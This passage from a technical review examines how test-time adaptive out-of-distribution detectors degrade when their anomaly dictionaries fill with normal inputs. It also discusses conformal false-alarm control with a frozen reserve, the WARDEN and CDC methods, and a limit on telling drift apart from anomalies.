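Balachandran tested 96 combinations of normal data, anomalies and feature extractor, covering images, text and documents. Anomalies made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrived in random order or in bursts.

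In bursty streams with at most 10% anomalies, the dictionary detector's AUROC averaged 0.163 lower than its frozen version's, and over 90% of its stored "anomalies" were normal inputs. A repeat of all 96 settings with five new random seeds gave an average loss of 0.114, so the size of the loss evidently depends on the seeds. The failure still recurred, with 84% of the repeat runs in this group doing worse than the frozen version and normal inputs making up 93% of the dictionaries. With 1% anomalies in bursts, AUROC was lower than the frozen version's in all 96 settings, by 0.41 in one of them.

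In a smaller experiment with 12 settings, storing more of each batch in the dictionary increased the average loss, from 0.08 when the detector stored 5% to 0.37 when it stored half.

The mirror-image detector, which stores the most normal-looking inputs in an ID bank, lost only 0.026 (0.028 in the repeat). When most inputs are normal, it rarely stores an abnormal one by mistake.

These numbers don't measure how much the published detectors would lose. Balachandran ran simplified versions of them on saved features, and adaptation didn't help these versions even when the bank was clean. Thousands of correctly labelled normal inputs changed AUROC by less than 0.005, and a clean OOD dictionary lowered it. AdaODD and TINS, by contrast, gained a lot from adapting, and TINS kept part of its advantage even with only 2% anomalies.

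One of the paper's confirmations is also weaker than it looks. In all 96 settings, the model's predicted critical share of anomalies matched the measured value to within a factor of about three. But Balachandran defines the critical share as the smallest share at which at least half of the dictionary is wrong. Since the dictionaries are worst when anomalies are rarest, both the predicted and measured values are usually just 1%, the smallest share tested.

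### Why an all-OOD stream hides this failure

The usual benchmark tests an OOD dictionary at π = 1, the only condition in which it can't be poisoned. The stream contains no normal inputs, so the detector can't store any in the dictionary. Both a and b are then zero, and the dictionary stays clean however long the test runs. This follows from the definition of a wrong admission, but it is an inference, since Balachandran tested nothing above 50% anomalies.

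The opposite holds for an ID bank. If the detector must add the most normal-looking part of each batch, every sample it adds from an all-OOD stream is an anomaly stored as normal. An all-OOD test would exaggerate that detector's problems, and a stream of normal data would hide them.

Rerunning the normal data after an all-OOD stream doesn't help, because it tests a dictionary with no wrong entries. Even after a realistic stream, rerunning only normal data could miss a failure. In Balachandran's bursty streams, the dictionary detector with its original threshold eventually flagged almost nothing. It would accept nearly all the normal data and so score close to 100% on ID reevaluation, even though its scores no longer reliably separated normal inputs from anomalies. A fixed test set that also contains anomalies would reveal this, as long as the detector first adapts to a long, mostly normal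 stream.

### Checking every verdict against a frozen reserve

A detector can keep its false alarm rate on target even while its scoring rule changes. Before deployment, the researcher sets aside a reserve of normal inputs and never adds to it. Whenever the detector updates its rule, it rescores the whole reserve with the new rule. It then flags a new input only if that input scores low compared with the reserve.

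The comparison uses a conformal p-value. With m inputs in the reserve,

p = (1 + number of reserve inputs that score no higher than the new input) / (m + 1),

and the detector flags the new input if p is at most α, the target false alarm rate. Suppose the reserve holds 99 inputs and the target is 5%. The detector flags a new input if at most four reserve inputs score as low. If the new input is normal, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

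This amounts to continuous ID reevaluation, except that the reserve effectively resets the threshold after each update, so the loss of normal data that Zhang and colleagues measured doesn't occur. Detectors gain nothing by lowering all their scores. The detector whose scores fall over time gives the reserve equally lowered scores. The one that scores every input −1,000 produces only ties, so p is always 1 and it flags nothing.

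The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling a new normal input together with the reserve doesn't change their joint distribution. In practice, new normal inputs have to come from the same source as the reserve, and the scoring rule has to treat the reserve and new inputs the same way.

Balachandran's claim that the result holds for "every adaptation rule" is too broad if the rule can learn from the reserve. If a detector stored the reserve in its ID bank, each reserve input would match its own stored copy. This would inflate the reserve's scores, and the detector would flag far too many new normal inputs. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a more careful condition, under which the rule may use both the reserve and the test inputs as long as shuffling them together wouldn't change the rule.

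Training data usually makes a poor reserve. In Balachandran's experiments, using it nearly doubled the false alarms. Calibrating on held-out data from the same source as the test inputs removed the excess. Shifting the training features to the new average didn't help, because the features differed mainly in their spread.

A small reserve is also risky. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that the basic guarantee is an average over possible reserves, so an unlucky reserve can produce too many false alarms indefinitely. For a fixed scoring rule and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points with 99 reserve inputs and 0.6 with 1,500.

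Controlling false alarms does not fix a poisoned dictionary, which may still rank anomalies above normal inputs. Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, also uses the reserve to decide what enters the dictionary. It scores each candidate with the original frozen detector, not the dictionary, so stored errors can't produce new ones. In the standard runs, at most 11.1% of the dictionary's entries were normal inputs, compared with over 90% without this gate.

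With the paper's settings of 64 inputs per batch and 1,500 in the reserve, WARDEN's gate admits nothing to the dictionary unless at least nine inputs in one batch look more anomalous than every input in the reserve. If 1% of a shuffled stream is anomalous, a batch contains fewer than one anomaly on average, so the dictionary will stay practically empty.

WARDEN also didn't improve detection. It ranks inputs by the frozen detector's score, so its AUROC is the same by design. It splits its false alarm budget between that score and the dictionary, and at the same target false alarm rate of 10%, it typically caught 11 percentage points fewer anomalies than the frozen detector, which used the whole budget. The experiments therefore show that a gate can make adaptation safe, but they don't show that the gated adaptation has any worthwhile benefit.

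### When drift and anomalies look the same

The reserve works only while normal data stay the same. If they drift, a detector without labels may be unable to tell the drift from anomalies. Balachandran shows this with two hypothetical worlds that produce identical streams.

A threshold that originally flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of normal inputs is applied to a stream of 10,000 inputs. In the first scenario, 500 of these are anomalies whose scores have the same distribution as that lowest 10%, so all 500 fall below the threshold. The other 9,500 are normal, and 950 of them also fall below it, for a total of 1,450.

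The second world has no anomalies, but the normal data have drifted, so 1,450 of the 10,000 normal inputs now fall below the threshold. The scores have the same distribution as in the first world. A detector without labels therefore receives the same information in both worlds and has to behave the same way.

To keep false alarms at 10% in the second world, the detector may flag only 1,000 of the 1,450 low-scoring inputs. In the first world, the same cut-off catches the same fraction of the anomalies, 1,000/1,450, or 69%. In general, a share α(1 − π) + π of the stream falls below the old threshold and the detector may flag only α, so the ceiling on the share of anomalies caught is

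α / (π + α(1 − π)).

With α = 0.10, the ceiling is 92% when 1% of the inputs are anomalies, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%. Someone with labels could catch every anomaly in the first world at the same false alarm rate.

This is a worst case. Anomalies that score far below all normal data are easier to catch, and drift often differs from contamination in ways that a single score doesn't capture. But a detector can use these differences only if its designer assumes something about what drift or anomalies look like.

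Blanchard and colleagues had found a related limit. A normal sample and an unlabelled mixture can give a fairly confident lower bound on the share of anomalies in the mixture, but no useful upper bound without further assumptions. A mixture that looks almost entirely normal could consist only of anomalies that resemble normal inputs. The lower bound also requires normal data that haven't drifted, so it doesn't help in Balachandran's two worlds either.

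Balachandran also offers CDC, a method for setting the threshold when normal data drift. It makes a deliberately high estimate of π and flags roughly the lowest-scoring α(1 − π) of recent inputs, less a small safety margin. With 5% anomalies and a target of 10%, it flags at most 950 of 10,000 inputs. Even if all 950 were normal, they would be only 10% of the 9,500 normal inputs.

The weak point is the estimate of π, which no one can verify without labels. An operator can instead set a maximum for π by policy, but the detector will then miss more anomalies. In 1,695 runs with noticeable drift and at most 10% anomalies, CDC kept the false alarm rate below its 10% target every time, averaging 4.2%. It typically caught 67% as many anomalies as a detector with the ideal threshold. That is close to the 69% ceiling, but the test anomalies weren't the worst case, so a better method might catch more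 of them.

As the share of anomalies approaches 1, the ceiling falls towards α. A detector that catches nearly all such anomalies in an all-OOD stream must be treating a change in the stream as contamination, which risks too many false alarms when normal data drift. That assumption improves scores on the usual benchmark because its normal data never change. When normal data do change, the ranking can reverse, as it did in *AUTO*'s test on corrupted photographs.
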